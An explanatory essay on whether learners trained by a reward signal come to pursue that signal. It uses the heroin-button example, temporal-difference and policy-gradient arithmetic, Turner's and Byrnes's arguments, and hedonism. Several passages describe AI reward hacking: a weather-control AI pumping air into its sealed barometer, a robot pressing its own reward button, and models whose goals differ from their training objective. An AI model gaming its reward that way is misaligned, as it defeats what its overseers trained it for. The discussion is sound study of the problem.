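# Why human preferences learned from a reward signal need not maximise that signal: the heroin example

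## The heroin button and the terms the argument needs

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a signal that marks the result as better or worse, and then tends to repeat what went well. Computer scientists build programs that work this way, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe animals. In a program the signal is a number that someone's code computes, while in a brain it is presumably some pattern of neural activity, though researchers disagree about which one. The signal has several names, and the most important here are "reward" and "valence".

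Suppose heroin drives the reward signal higher than anything in ordinary life can. Most people would still refuse a button that pumped the drug into their brains. Their refusal seems to conflict with the idea that if a reward signal shapes what people want, they must want the signal itself, or at least the good feeling that comes with it. People may never have aimed at the signal. Or they may aim at it but refuse the button for a more ordinary reason, such as fear of addiction.

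### Three environments

The heroin button comes from a comment under *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, a post by Gordon Worley that was online by the start of 2020. Worley wanted a precise account of human values for building safe AI. He proposed that the brain builds values from valence, which he treats as a feedback signal, and he hoped that measuring valence would take less guesswork than inferring values from behaviour. A commenter replied that this approach would run into much the same difficulties.

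The commenter begins with the environment where humans evolved, in which people behaved as if they wanted nourishing food and reproduction. People today behave as if they want tasty food and sex, though the underlying appetites need not have changed much. Where the sweetest thing around is ripe fruit, a creature that wants sweetness eats the same meals as one that wants nourishment, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. Sweet shops and contraceptives make the difference visible. The commenter then extends this reasoning to the button. If people were given a device that pumps heroin into their brains, they might behave as if they wanted heroin.

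The commenter then turns from behaviour to valence. People today do not want anyone to drug them to maximise some neural signal. But if they had grown up on super-heroin, an imagined drug that raises the signal far higher than any natural cause does, they would probably want it and little else.

The claims that people do not want the heroin and that they might behave as if they wanted it are in some tension, but both can be true if pressing the button changes what a person wants. Someone can sincerely not want a first dose but, after ten doses, want almost nothing except another.

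From these cases the commenter concludes that people are not optimisers of valence. They are "the learned behavior of a system" that uses valence for its training. The claim is about where wants come from. The signal did its work during a person's upbringing, in a world of meals, friends and scraped knees, and it left behind a set of preferences about such things. Those preferences now do the choosing. A refusal of heroin still makes sense, on this account, as the product of a process that tends towards higher valence and has run into conditions unlike the ones it learned in. Machine-learning researchers call that mismatch distributional shift. (The commenter also counts the refusal as a perfectly valid preference, which is a further claim.)

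Across the three cases, the innate machinery stays the same while the wants change, so nobody could work out a person's wants from the machinery alone. But the cases don't show that the person is not a maximiser, because a maximiser would also want different things in different surroundings. An investor who cares only about money might buy land in one decade and shares in the next. The ancestors who wanted fruit and the people raised on super-heroin could likewise both be pursuing the reward signal by whatever means their surroundings offer.

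The argument depends mainly on the refusal, in which a person knows of a larger source of the signal than any other, could have it, and turns it down. But a far-sighted maximiser could also refuse real heroin, because tolerance, withdrawal and a fair chance of an early death could lower the total signal over a lifetime. To rule out this explanation, one has to imagine a "clean" super-heroin with no withdrawal, tolerance or other drawbacks. A person who fully believed that description and still refused would be hard to describe as a maximiser of the signal. The comment does not mention heroin's drawbacks, so its example does not settle whether the person is a maximiser.

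### Four things that go by the name of reward

Part of the disagreement about the button comes from the word "reward", which writers use for at least four different things. A mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese provides an example of each.

In its narrowest use, "reward" means the training signal, which Andrew Barto defines in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the learner receives some representation of the state of its surroundings and picks one of the actions available in that state. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a real number, and finds itself in a new state. The definition does not require that the number feel like anything, or that the learner know the number exists. "Reward signal" is the safest name for this quantity. In the mouse, it would be whatever brain event the cheese triggers and learning then uses.

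The next term is the value estimate, the learner's stored prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Once the mouse has heard the sound often enough, the sound itself becomes attractive, even though it can't be eaten. *Evidentialism about Reward* (Paul de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a twenty-dollar bill, which works in the same way. Psychologists call the bill and the sound secondary reinforcers because they are attractive for what they predict. Food, sex and bodily harm are primary reinforcers, which set off the reward signal innately. When people call money "rewarding" in everyday speech, they mean that it has a high value estimate.

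A third use refers to felt pleasure. Philosophers often reserve the word "valence" for this or for something close to it. In *Valence*, Luca Barlassina explains that an experience has valence if it feels good or bad. Happiness, for example, feels good, and fear feels bad. In *On Valence*, Peter Carruthers describes valence as the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of all desires, emotions and moods, and reports a growing view that it is also the common currency of intuitive decisions. This would explain how people can compare a holiday with a new roof, because the brain would convert both into amounts of one quantity and compare those.

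The commenter grants only for the sake of argument that there is a single quantity of this kind. *Values, Valence, and Alignment* quotes evidence for it from Carruthers, including the finding that the painkiller Tylenol blunts grief and pleasure as well as physical pain. Moderate pain can also feel pleasant to people who expected worse. We would expect both results if good and bad feelings shared a mechanism, but they don't prove this, since one drug can act on several systems at once.

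Not everyone who writes about valence means a feeling, which causes much confusion. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the word for a signal that determines whether the brain keeps a thought, which may then lead to action, or discards it and searches, partly at random, for another. Valence in this sense tracks how motivating a thought is, so the thought of getting up to feed a crying baby at four in the morning can have positive valence without being at all enjoyable. Worley instead uses the word for a message from one part of the brain to others to do more or less of something. The commenter is answering Worley, so "valence" in the heroin comment is best understood as the reward signal, leaving aside the question of pleasure.

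Finally, "reward" can mean the thing in the world that triggered the signal, in this case the cheese. Parents use the word this way when they promise a child a reward for tidying up.

In the mouse's cage, all four occur together. The cheese arrives, the signal fires, the mouse presumably enjoys the cheese, and its value estimate for the sound rises. The heroin button separates them. It delivers an enormous training signal and, by most accounts, great pleasure, but nothing comparable to the cheese, such as a meal, a friend or a finished piece of work. Someone who has never pressed it may have any stored value estimate for pressing it, including a very low one. "People do not maximise reward" can therefore mean four different things, depending on what "reward" refers to, and the heroin example supports some of these claims better than others. It would be strange to say, for instance, that a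 person who refuses the button is acting against their own value estimates, since the refusal is some evidence that their estimate for pressing it is low.

### Wireheading

A person who pressed the button would be wireheading, which means triggering one's own reward signal directly, without the events that normally cause it. Larry Niven coined the term in a 1969 novella about people with a wire in the brain's reward centre. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Wireheading* defines it narrowly as artificially stimulating the brain to experience pleasure, usually with an electric current. It also gives a wider definition that includes any method of producing good feelings directly while missing what people actually value. Cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling are existing examples under the wider definition.

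Both of those definitions rest on pleasure, which may be a mistake, according to the page. Some evidence suggests that reward and pleasure are distinct, and that most forms of wireheading imagined so far would therefore make a person want to continue without making them happy. Defining wireheading in terms of the signal avoids the question of whether reward and pleasure are distinct. It also avoids assuming that the wirehead is missing something valuable, which is part of what people disagree about.

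In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong takes it as fairly clear that a human wirehead swaps genuine experiences for stimulation of part of the brain, but he finds wireheading much harder to define for a machine. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising the air pressure. If the AI seals its barometer in a box and pumps air into the box, the pressure at the sensor really does rise. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the reward was for, which we can't tell from the reading alone. Artificial sweeteners raise a milder version of the same problem for people.

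### How a signal becomes a preference

The usual account of how a reward signal turns into a value estimate is the temporal-difference rule. It has two lines:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the state the learner has just left, s′ (read "s prime") is the state it has just entered, and r is the reward signal it receives on the way. V(s) is the value estimate for the old state, the learner's current prediction of all the reward still to come from there, and V(s′) is the same for the new state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts compared with reward now. The first line gives δ, the reward prediction error, which is the reward received, plus what the learner now expects, minus what it expected before. In the second line, the arrow means "becomes", and the learning rate α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, sets how far the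 old estimate moves in response to the error.

De Font-Reaulx illustrates the rule with the mouse. A sound plays (s), and then cheese arrives (s′), with r = 1. He uses a simplified version in which γ and α are in effect both 1, so the mouse learns everything in a single trial. With α = 0.5 it learns more gradually. If the sound starts with a value of 0 and nothing of interest follows the cheese, V(s′) is 0 throughout and γ makes no difference.

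| Trial | V(sound) before | r | δ | V(sound) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial the cheese is a complete surprise, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the mouse adds half of that error to its estimate. On the second trial the mouse half expects the cheese, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third it is 0.25. After ten trials the value of the sound would be about 0.999 and the error on the next trial about 0.001. The mouse still gets the same reward on every trial (r = 1), but it has almost nothing left to learn from it.

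The rule also lowers values. If the experimenter plays the sound a fourth time and withholds the cheese, then δ = 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the value of the sound drops by half, to about 0.44.

Value can also spread backwards to events that no reward has directly followed. Suppose that after the third trial the experimenter flashes a light just before the sound. The step from light to sound brings no cheese, so r = 0. But the mouse has moved from a state worth nothing to one worth 0.875, and with γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79. The light ends up with a value of about 0.39. The rule updates values after a rise in expectation just as it does after cheese. In this way, value can spread from the taste of food to a coin, and from the coin to a job advertisement. If the cheese stopped for good, the sound would lose its value over repeated trials and the light would then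 lose its own, so these values still depend on r as long as the animal keeps checking what follows the light and the sound.

Neuroscientists became very interested in the rule because of dopamine, a chemical released by certain cells deep in the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the activity of these cells resembles δ. If they were right, dopamine tracks the error rather than the reward, so a well-trained mouse's dopamine cells would respond little to cheese it fully expected. By the tenth piece of cheese, r and δ are very different, so anyone who speaks of people "chasing dopamine" needs to specify which one they mean.

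The same arithmetic applies to the comment's super-heroin. Suppose the drug has an r of 100, α is still 0.5, the starting value is 0, and whatever follows has negligible value. For a person who grew up with the button, three presses raise the value of pressing to 87.5, a hundred times the value the sound gained from three pieces of cheese. For a person who has never pressed it, the second line of the rule has never run on that state, so the value of pressing is still at its starting point. The first person wants the button badly, but the second need not want it at all, even though both have the same innate signal and learning rule.

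The learner in this toy example keeps one number for each state and updates it only by visiting that state, whereas people hear about heroin from others and can think ahead. A learner that planned with a model of the world could work out that the button was worth 100 without ever pressing it. So the arithmetic shows that a reward signal can train a learner that doesn't seek that signal, but it doesn't settle whether humans are such learners.

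### Teacher and target

In textbook theory, reward has two roles. An ideal reinforcement learner, by definition, maximises the expected discounted sum of reward, so reward is what the learner is trying to get. The learner also uses reward to correct its estimates. De Font-Reaulx treats these as two separate demands on whatever serves as reward in people. It must be simple enough for an innate signal to supply, and also something a person could be trying to achieve. The puzzle of reward is his name for the difficulty of finding one thing that meets both demands.

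The temporal-difference rule describes only how the mouse learns to make predictions, with r entering after each step as a correction. To explain behaviour, we have to add a rule for choosing actions, for example that the mouse goes wherever V is highest. We can then describe the mouse in two ways. The first is that it pursues reward as well as it knows how, because it follows V, which is an estimate of future reward. The second is that it pursues sounds and the places where it finds cheese, because its stored values belong to those, and reward only explains why it came to pursue them.

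In the cage the two descriptions predict the same movements, just as a taste for sweetness and a need for nourishment once led to the same fruit, but they predict different choices about the button. A reward maximiser, in the strict sense, is an agent that reliably picks more reward even when that means giving up the things that used to come with it. A person, unlike a mouse, can understand what the button would do, believe that it would raise the signal higher than ever before, and still have to decide whether that is a reason to press it. The question is whether being trained by a signal makes a creature aim at it.

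## The view that people want what led to reward, not reward itself

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training a learner with a reward signal does not usually make it aim at that signal. The essay is mostly about AI systems, but its central example is a person eating pizza, and Turner thinks similar reasoning explains why people usually don't wirehead.

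Suppose a person goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers the reward signal, which triggers credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier thoughts or actions a reward strengthens. Turner suggests that the person may have thought that it would be fun to see their friends, that the pizza shop was nearby, that they should take out their wallet, and that they should bite the slice near their mouth. Credit assignment makes thoughts like these more likely in similar situations, and none of them is about reward. After a few hundred such evenings, the person has a strong tendency to seek out friends and pizza shops, but no particular tendency to seek out the reward signal itself.

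Turner and a colleague, Quintin Pope, later built a theory of human values on this idea. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, uses the example of seeing a friend smile. The reward strengthens whatever led to the smile, such as deciding to meet or telling a joke. This creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts, such as when the friend is nearby. If people's values consist mostly of shards, then when someone who has never taken heroin is offered it, the only shards that become active may be ones that oppose taking it.

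Turner's "reward optimizer" is a reward maximiser in the strict sense, one that would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. It need not have an explicit idea of reward, since the definition depends only on its choices.

He thinks agents that seek reward itself are possible. If the diner had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would strengthen that thought, and over many meals the person would come to act more and more for the sake of reward. So the argument depends on what people are thinking just before good things happen, which is hard to check. Someone reaching for a slice is surely thinking about how good it will taste, and it isn't obvious whether that thought is about pizza or about reward.

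Turner accepts that people care about pleasure to some degree, and denies only that reward is usually their main aim. He guesses that if people had to choose between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza, most would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. A person offered the heroin button would have to weigh a modest wish to feel good against everything else they care about.

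### Reward as a multiplier

The 2022 argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that AI developers use widely. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The mouse's learning rule adjusted a value estimate, whereas these methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, a learner that takes action a in situation s and receives reward R then changes itself as follows:

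θ ← θ + η · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ (theta) is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the connection strengths in a neural network, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The term ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction in which to change those numbers to make that action more likely in that situation. The step size η (eta) is a small positive number. If an episode contains several actions, the learner computes this term for each action and multiplies each one by the reward for the whole episode.

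Suppose the diner has only two options, pizza with friends or going home. The policy keeps a score for each and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Both scores start at 0, so each option has a probability of 0.5. The diner happens to choose pizza. For this policy, the nudge raises pizza's score by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and lowers home's score by 0.5, before multiplication by η and R. With η = 0.5, different rewards have these effects:

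| Reward R | New score for pizza | New score for home | Probability of pizza next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.99 |

The reward, R, sets the size of the change, and a negative reward reverses it. What the learner perceived and did determines which tendency changes (here, the tendency to choose pizza in this situation). The learner need not receive R as an input, and it keeps no record of R after the update. The formula includes only the reward for the action the learner took, so, as with the mouse's rule, heroin's reward changes nothing until the learner takes heroin.

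Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" because "reward" sounds like something anyone would want. He imagines a trainer who presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's thoughts at those moments are presumably about rubbish and bins, so those thoughts grow stronger. Later the robot works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Turner asks why it would, since pressing the button would make it more inclined to press again, and nothing in its history has given it a reason to want that.

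A fair objection is that the update formula comes from the mathematics of maximising reward. Averaged over everything the policy might do, the update points in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. Some people in the field even hold that a reinforcement learning agent optimises reward by definition. Turner replies that the update improves the policy locally, on the situations the learner actually meets, and that this describes how the policy changes without settling what the finished agent pursues. That seems right, but many small changes could still add up to an agent that does pursue reward.

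This formula also differs somewhat from how a brain works. The mouse's rule stores value estimates, which are predictions of reward, so that learner does represent reward in some form. Turner limits his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn from past reward without learning a model of the world. He is less sure about systems that plan or that start from a pretrained language model.

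### Why convergence theorems do not settle it

Mathematicians have proved that certain learners converge, meaning that with enough experience they settle on the behaviour that earns the most reward. If people were such learners, it would hardly matter what they were thinking about while eating pizza.

Value iteration is one such method. It repeatedly updates each state's estimated value from those of its neighbours, so value spreads backwards from a large reward, as it did from the mouse's sound to the light. Suppose a drug with a reward of 100 lies twenty steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Once the value has spread back to the learner's position, it is 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12. If the best thing nearby is worth 2, the learner sets off for the drug. Turner points out that if theorems like this applied to people, their own learning algorithm could force them to become addicts. Most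 people don't cross borders to get drugs, though some do.

Value iteration requires a complete model of the world, including its rewards. A learner without such a model has to find the rewards by trying things. The best-known theorem for that case concerns Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of the value of each action in each state. Given suitable learning rates, the estimates converge on the correct values with probability 1 if the learner stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. For a person, that would include repeatedly injecting heroin, as well as actions likely to be fatal, such as jumping off roofs.

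In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour eventually in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never permanently abandon an option, because in some environment consistent with everything it has seen so far, one more try would bring maximal reward for ever. So it keeps trying everything, including whatever would destroy it. With probability 1, it ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it has lost any means of destroying itself.

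Their proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment gives near-maximal reward forever. That would rule out something like a clean super-heroin, but they add that the result also holds for all existing agents of this kind without the assumption. One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though not knowing bothered him.

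An agent that takes into account the reward it loses by exploring can sensibly stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes and a 25% chance that the option gives 1 from the very start. With a discount factor of 0.9, and on a scale where receiving 1 for ever is worth 1, trying the uncertain option once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. The safe option is worth 0.5, so the agent should try the uncertain one. But if it tries that option at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that the option will ever give 1 is only 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most about 0.46. The agent should then never try it again, even though it may be missing the highest possible reward for the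 rest of its existence.

This example supports Turner's view less than it might appear to. It shows that a learner can never collect a large reward even though its learning works correctly, but the agent in the example maximises expected reward by construction. A person who has never tried heroin could be avoiding it for the same kind of reason, so incomplete exploration is consistent with the person wanting either reward itself or the things that led to it.

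Some learners never rule out any action completely but are still far too slow. A softmax policy like the diner's always gives every action some probability, and policy-gradient learning with such a policy does converge in theory. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state in which the number of updates needed to come close to the best behaviour is at least

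(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As γ approaches 1, so that the learner cares about a more distant future, the exponent itself grows exponentially. They gave the learner exact gradients and started it with equal probabilities for all actions, so neither bad luck nor an initial prejudice explains the delay. It is a worst case, designed to be hard, and a variant called natural policy gradient reaches a good policy in a number of updates that does not depend on the number of states. Still, a guarantee of this kind, with no useful time limit, tells us little about what someone will want at thirty.

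People also have some control over what they explore. Singh et al. describe a trade-off that all reinforcement learning algorithms face between taking the action that looks best now and trying actions that might improve the learner's knowledge. A program usually makes this trade-off by a fixed formula, but a person can make it deliberately. In the 2025 post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes writes that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which a person avoids an experience because they foresee that it would change their desires. Turner expects a sufficiently intelligent robot to avoid pressing the button for the same reason, since it cares about rubbish now and would foresee that pressing the button would make it stop caring.

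This explanation is incomplete, because a learner that could foresee the button changing its desires could also foresee the reward. We still need to know why the first forecast determines its choice and the second does not. On Turner's view, the learner judges both forecasts by its present desires, which past credit assignment attached to rubbish, friends, or work.

### Evolution and the argument from selection

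One can also argue for reward-seeking without following the learning process step by step. Training favours policies that earn more reward. A policy that aims at reward should earn more than one that aims at something else, so enough training should produce a policy that aims at reward.

Turner replies that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have produced animals that aim at inclusive genetic fitness, because natural selection favours it. Inclusive genetic fitness is roughly the number of copies of an animal's genes that it and its relatives pass on. But evolution produced animals that want food, sex and company, and humans invented contraceptives. So a process can select for something without its products aiming at it. AI safety researchers were already familiar with this general point. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had discussed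 how a trained model's goals could differ from the goals its developers used to select it.

Turner adds that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. Which kind of agent emerges must depend on something else, such as which of these targets the learner finds easiest to pick out.

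The comparison with evolution shows that an inference is invalid, which is all Turner needs from it, but it doesn't show that training fails to produce reward maximisers. Fitness is also a poor stand-in for reward. Our distant ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness and could hardly have noticed which of their choices raised it, and selection can revise a design only once a generation. Reward, by contrast, arrives many times a day, and people have long had a usable concept of feeling good. Many people also want children and grandchildren who do well, which is fairly close to wanting fitness, and more generations of selection in a world with contraceptives would probably strengthen that wish.

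The red-object argument holds only if reward always matches the goal. If the trainer sometimes presses the button for a room that merely looks tidy, a robot that works for the button will get more reward than one that works for tidiness, and training will favour it. Such mismatches are common, and for people they include artificial sweeteners as well as drugs. Turner's side can respond that training won't produce an advantageous trait unless there is a path to it. Wolves would catch more prey with sniper rifles, but no series of mutations would give them rifles. Whether a series of small updates can turn a robot that likes tidy rooms into one that works for the button depends on details of the learner that are missing from both the selection argument and the reply.

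### Where the credit goes

Byrnes considers learners that plan, which are closer to people than Turner's policy-gradient learners are. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he imagines a planner called DEDRA, who starts with no desires, and a demon who edits her desires. The demon sees the reward signal and compares it with how much DEDRA wanted what she got. If she wanted something by 10 points and it brought a reward of −5, the demon lowers its desirability. He understands nothing about the world, so he relies on rules of thumb, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever DEDRA is thinking about at the time.

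The demon stands for credit assignment, and DEDRA's desires are her value estimates. Together they form a system that tends to maximise reward. DEDRA herself plans to get what she desires, and she will desire reward only if she has a concept of it and the demon assigns credit to that concept. Byrnes gives several reasons why most of the credit should go to other concepts.

One of them is timing. If credit goes mainly to what was on the learner's mind slightly before the reward prediction error, it will tend to fall on causes, since causes come first. For example, a person who gets food poisoning from oysters develops an aversion to the taste of oysters, even though they ate them a few hours earlier, because the brain cells that represent tastes stay flagged for hours after they fire. The aversion is useful because it attaches to the food that made them sick. But timing is not perfectly reliable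 protection. Byrnes also thinks that when someone is punched in the back while thinking about a television programme, their attention usually moves to the pain before credit is assigned, so they don't come to dread the programme. By the same reasoning, a sudden rush of pleasure might draw attention to itself and get some of the credit.

Another reason is blocking, a well-known effect in the psychology of learning. Once one cue predicts a reward, later cues that predict the same reward gain little value. In a typical experiment, which uses a shock instead of a reward, an animal first learns that a tone comes before the shock. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the shock, and the animal learns very little about the light. A small extension of the temporal-difference rule produces this effect. The learner predicts the sum of the two cues' values, so the error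 is δ = r − (V₁ + V₂), and each cue's value changes by αδ.

Byrnes applies this to candy. A child learns early that eating candy brings reward. With r = 1 and α = 0.5, the value of candy is 0.875 after three pieces, like the mouse's sound. Years later the child learns that candy causes certain signals in the brain, and eats the next piece with both ideas in mind. The error is 1 − 0.875 = 0.125, so each idea gains only 0.0625. The two values now add up to 1, so the error is zero and learning stops. If both ideas had been new, each would have gained 0.5, eight times as much. The idea of the reward signal comes late, after most of the credit for reward has already gone to things like food and friends.

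Blocking works only where something already predicts the reward. A first dose of heroin brings far more reward than anything the person has learned to expect, so the prediction error is huge and leaves a lot of credit to assign. Researchers have tested this implication in animals with drug rewards. A better predictor can also replace the first one. For someone who has been rewarded by candy, praise and money, the single concept "this will feel good" might predict all of these rewards more accurately than any one of the three does alone. Turner allows for something like this when he notes that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more often than thoughts about any particular task.

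Byrnes also suggests, more tentatively, that the brain has built-in biases about which causes can get credit for which outcomes. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel nauseous at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel nauseous at a sound. If the brain has a similar bias towards simple sensory patterns, then the taste of candy can get credit for a reward more easily than an abstract idea about one's own neurons can.

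The idea of reward will still get some credit, because it will sometimes be on a person's mind at the right moment. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is the desire for more reward "other things equal", from a strong one, which is the desire for more reward and nothing else. Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one, at least if wireheading can be equated with hedonism, which he isn't sure about. The strong drive, as he defines it, is easy to avoid, because a learner lacks it once any credit has gone to something other than reward.

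A person might care about many things and still care about reward enough to press the button, so we can't predict what the person will do just from knowing that the drive is weak in Byrnes's sense. The drive may also change in strength. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which is about future AI systems with brain-like learning, Byrnes argues that continued learning makes desires match ever more closely whatever the reward signal actually responds to. On his account, blocking and timing slow this process, and deliberately avoiding certain experiences can prevent parts of it.

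### Work, friends and an untried drug

In a small numerical model, the same learner could refuse a drug and later keep choosing it. Each day the learner chooses between work, friends and the drug, and picks whichever has the highest value estimate. It has plenty of experience of work and friends, and accurately estimates their values at 1 and 2. It has never tried the drug, and estimates its value at −3 from hearsay. The drug's true reward is 10. For simplicity, each estimate covers only that day's reward.

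The learner will choose to see friends every day, because the reward of 2 matches its estimate and its estimates for the other options never change. Suppose someone then forces it to take the drug once. The prediction error is 10 − (−3) = 13, so with a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for the drug rises by 6.5.

| | Work | Friends | Drug | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any dose | 1 | 2 | −3 | Friends |
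| After one dose | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | Drug |
| After two doses | 1 | 2 | 6.75 | Drug |
| After three doses | 1 | 2 | 8.375 | Drug |

The first dose is forced, but the learner chooses every later one itself. Friends are worth as much to it as they were before the first dose, and the drug was already worth 10 then.

Whether the learner switches to the drug after a single dose depends on the learning rate. With α = 0.1, one dose raises the drug's estimate only to −1.7, and the learner goes back to its friends. It would take five forced doses to raise the estimate above 2. So the model also allows for people who try a drug once and don't return to it.

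A learner that explores at random will eventually take the first dose without being forced. Suppose that on 10% of days it picks one of the three options by chance. Its daily probability of picking the drug is then 0.1 × 1/3, or 1 in 30, so the first dose comes after 30 days on average. About 36% of such learners would still not have tried the drug after 30 days, but only about four in a million would not have tried it after a year. The convergence theorems require this kind of exploration, which is why learners that meet their conditions become addicted so reliably. If the learner explores only options that it doesn't expect to be terrible, or decides never to try the drug, it may never take the first dose.

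*AGI and Wireheading*, a post on an online forum about brain-inspired AI, describes a similar change in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Before someone first takes heroin, the basal ganglia may recognise a general pattern, "I am going to feel really good", but this prediction is indirect and theoretical, and a worry about neglecting their family can outweigh it. Afterwards, the basal ganglia have stored the specific plan together with the enormous reward that followed, and they constantly promote that plan. On this account, the untried drug is somewhat attractive from the start, and the −3 in the model would be its net value after the worries are included.

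The numbers in the table reproduce both the refusal and the capture in the heroin comment, but someone who believes in reward maximisation could accept all of them. On that reading, the learner always wanted reward, held a false belief about the drug, and corrected it when it got better evidence. We can't tell the two readings apart in this model because one number represents both the learner's belief about the reward and the strength of its desire. If someone convinced the learner that the drug's true reward was 10, it would have to start wanting the drug.

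Turner and Byrnes's view requires that desire can fail to follow belief, so that a person can be sure the drug's reward is 10 while the estimate that drives their choices stays low. Byrnes reports something like this about himself. He has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels mostly neutral when he imagines taking it.

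## The view that people do pursue the signal

Someone choosing between two flats will often imagine living in each and choose the one that feels better to imagine. If all decisions work this way, a signal of good and bad feeling determines every choice, and it is natural to conclude that people pursue the feeling itself. Philosophers call this conclusion psychological or motivational hedonism. The publisher's description of Carruthers's *Human Motives* (2024) defines it as the claim that people do everything to gain pleasure and avoid pain, both broadly understood. The evidence for this view is better than critics suggest when they object that it would make love and science mere means to reward.

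### One scale for every choice

Carruthers (2018) collected much of this evidence in *Valence and Value*. One connected brain network responds to good things as different as sex and money, whether people see them, touch them or only imagine them. It includes evaluative regions deep in the brain and areas at the front of the cortex that receive their output. Expectations also affect pain and pleasure in similar ways, apparently through the same mechanisms. People who expect strong pain tend to feel more pain, and people who expect a good wine enjoy it more.

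Economic experiments also support this view. Julia Haas's guide to reinforcement learning for philosophers describes the usual method. Researchers offer people a series of choices, infer from those choices how much each option is worth to the person, and then look for brain activity that rises and falls with that worth. People value an offer of money less when it comes with a harder mental task, so researchers can express the burden of effort as an amount of money. The brain appears to register that burden in the same general-purpose machinery that values other things.

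On Carruthers's account, valence plays a part in both learning and choice. In learning, it plays the role of r in the mouse's rule. When people plan, they imagine the alternatives and respond to each with some amount of good or bad feeling. They generally choose the one with the highest overall valence, unless an existing goal interferes. So the same quantity both trains people and guides their decisions. This is the strongest support for the view that people pursue the signal, because Turner's argument relied on keeping those two roles separate.

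The evidence is stronger for some choices than for others. People often act on an intention they formed earlier, without feeling anything about it at the time, and Carruthers only tentatively suggests that such intentions originally come from valence. A shared network is also weaker evidence than it seems, since one region can contain separate groups of cells that do different things. In the later article *On Valence*, Carruthers prefers "common scale" to "common currency" because largely distinct networks process positive and negative valence, even though people can trade one off against the other.

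### What a pleasant feeling is about

Carruthers does not think this evidence shows that people seek pleasant feelings. On his theory, valence represents value roughly as a glance at a crowd of dots represents their number. An animal that sees about thirty dots can tell them from forty but not from thirty-five, and it needs no concept of thirty to do so. Similarly, the pleasure of imagining a slice of cake presents the cake as good to some degree. This value is adaptive value, roughly what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, along with whatever a person has since learned to associate with it.

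If this is right, the pleasure is about the cake. Barlassina and Hayward hold instead that a pleasant experience contains something like a command, "more of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. Carruthers points out that if valence drives all decisions, their theory leads to a form of hedonism, because every decision would then be an attempt to get or avoid some experience.

He argues against the command theory partly on the grounds that people stare at gruesome accidents. If their horror were a command to have less of the sight, they should look away. He also argues that commands to act should appear near the brain's planning and movement areas, whereas valence signals appear elsewhere. Finally, he sees no need to add a command, since valence carries information about value on either theory. None of these arguments seems decisive. An onlooker may be both horrified and curious, and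 so receive two conflicting commands, and nobody knows whether a very general command would have to be near the areas that control movement.

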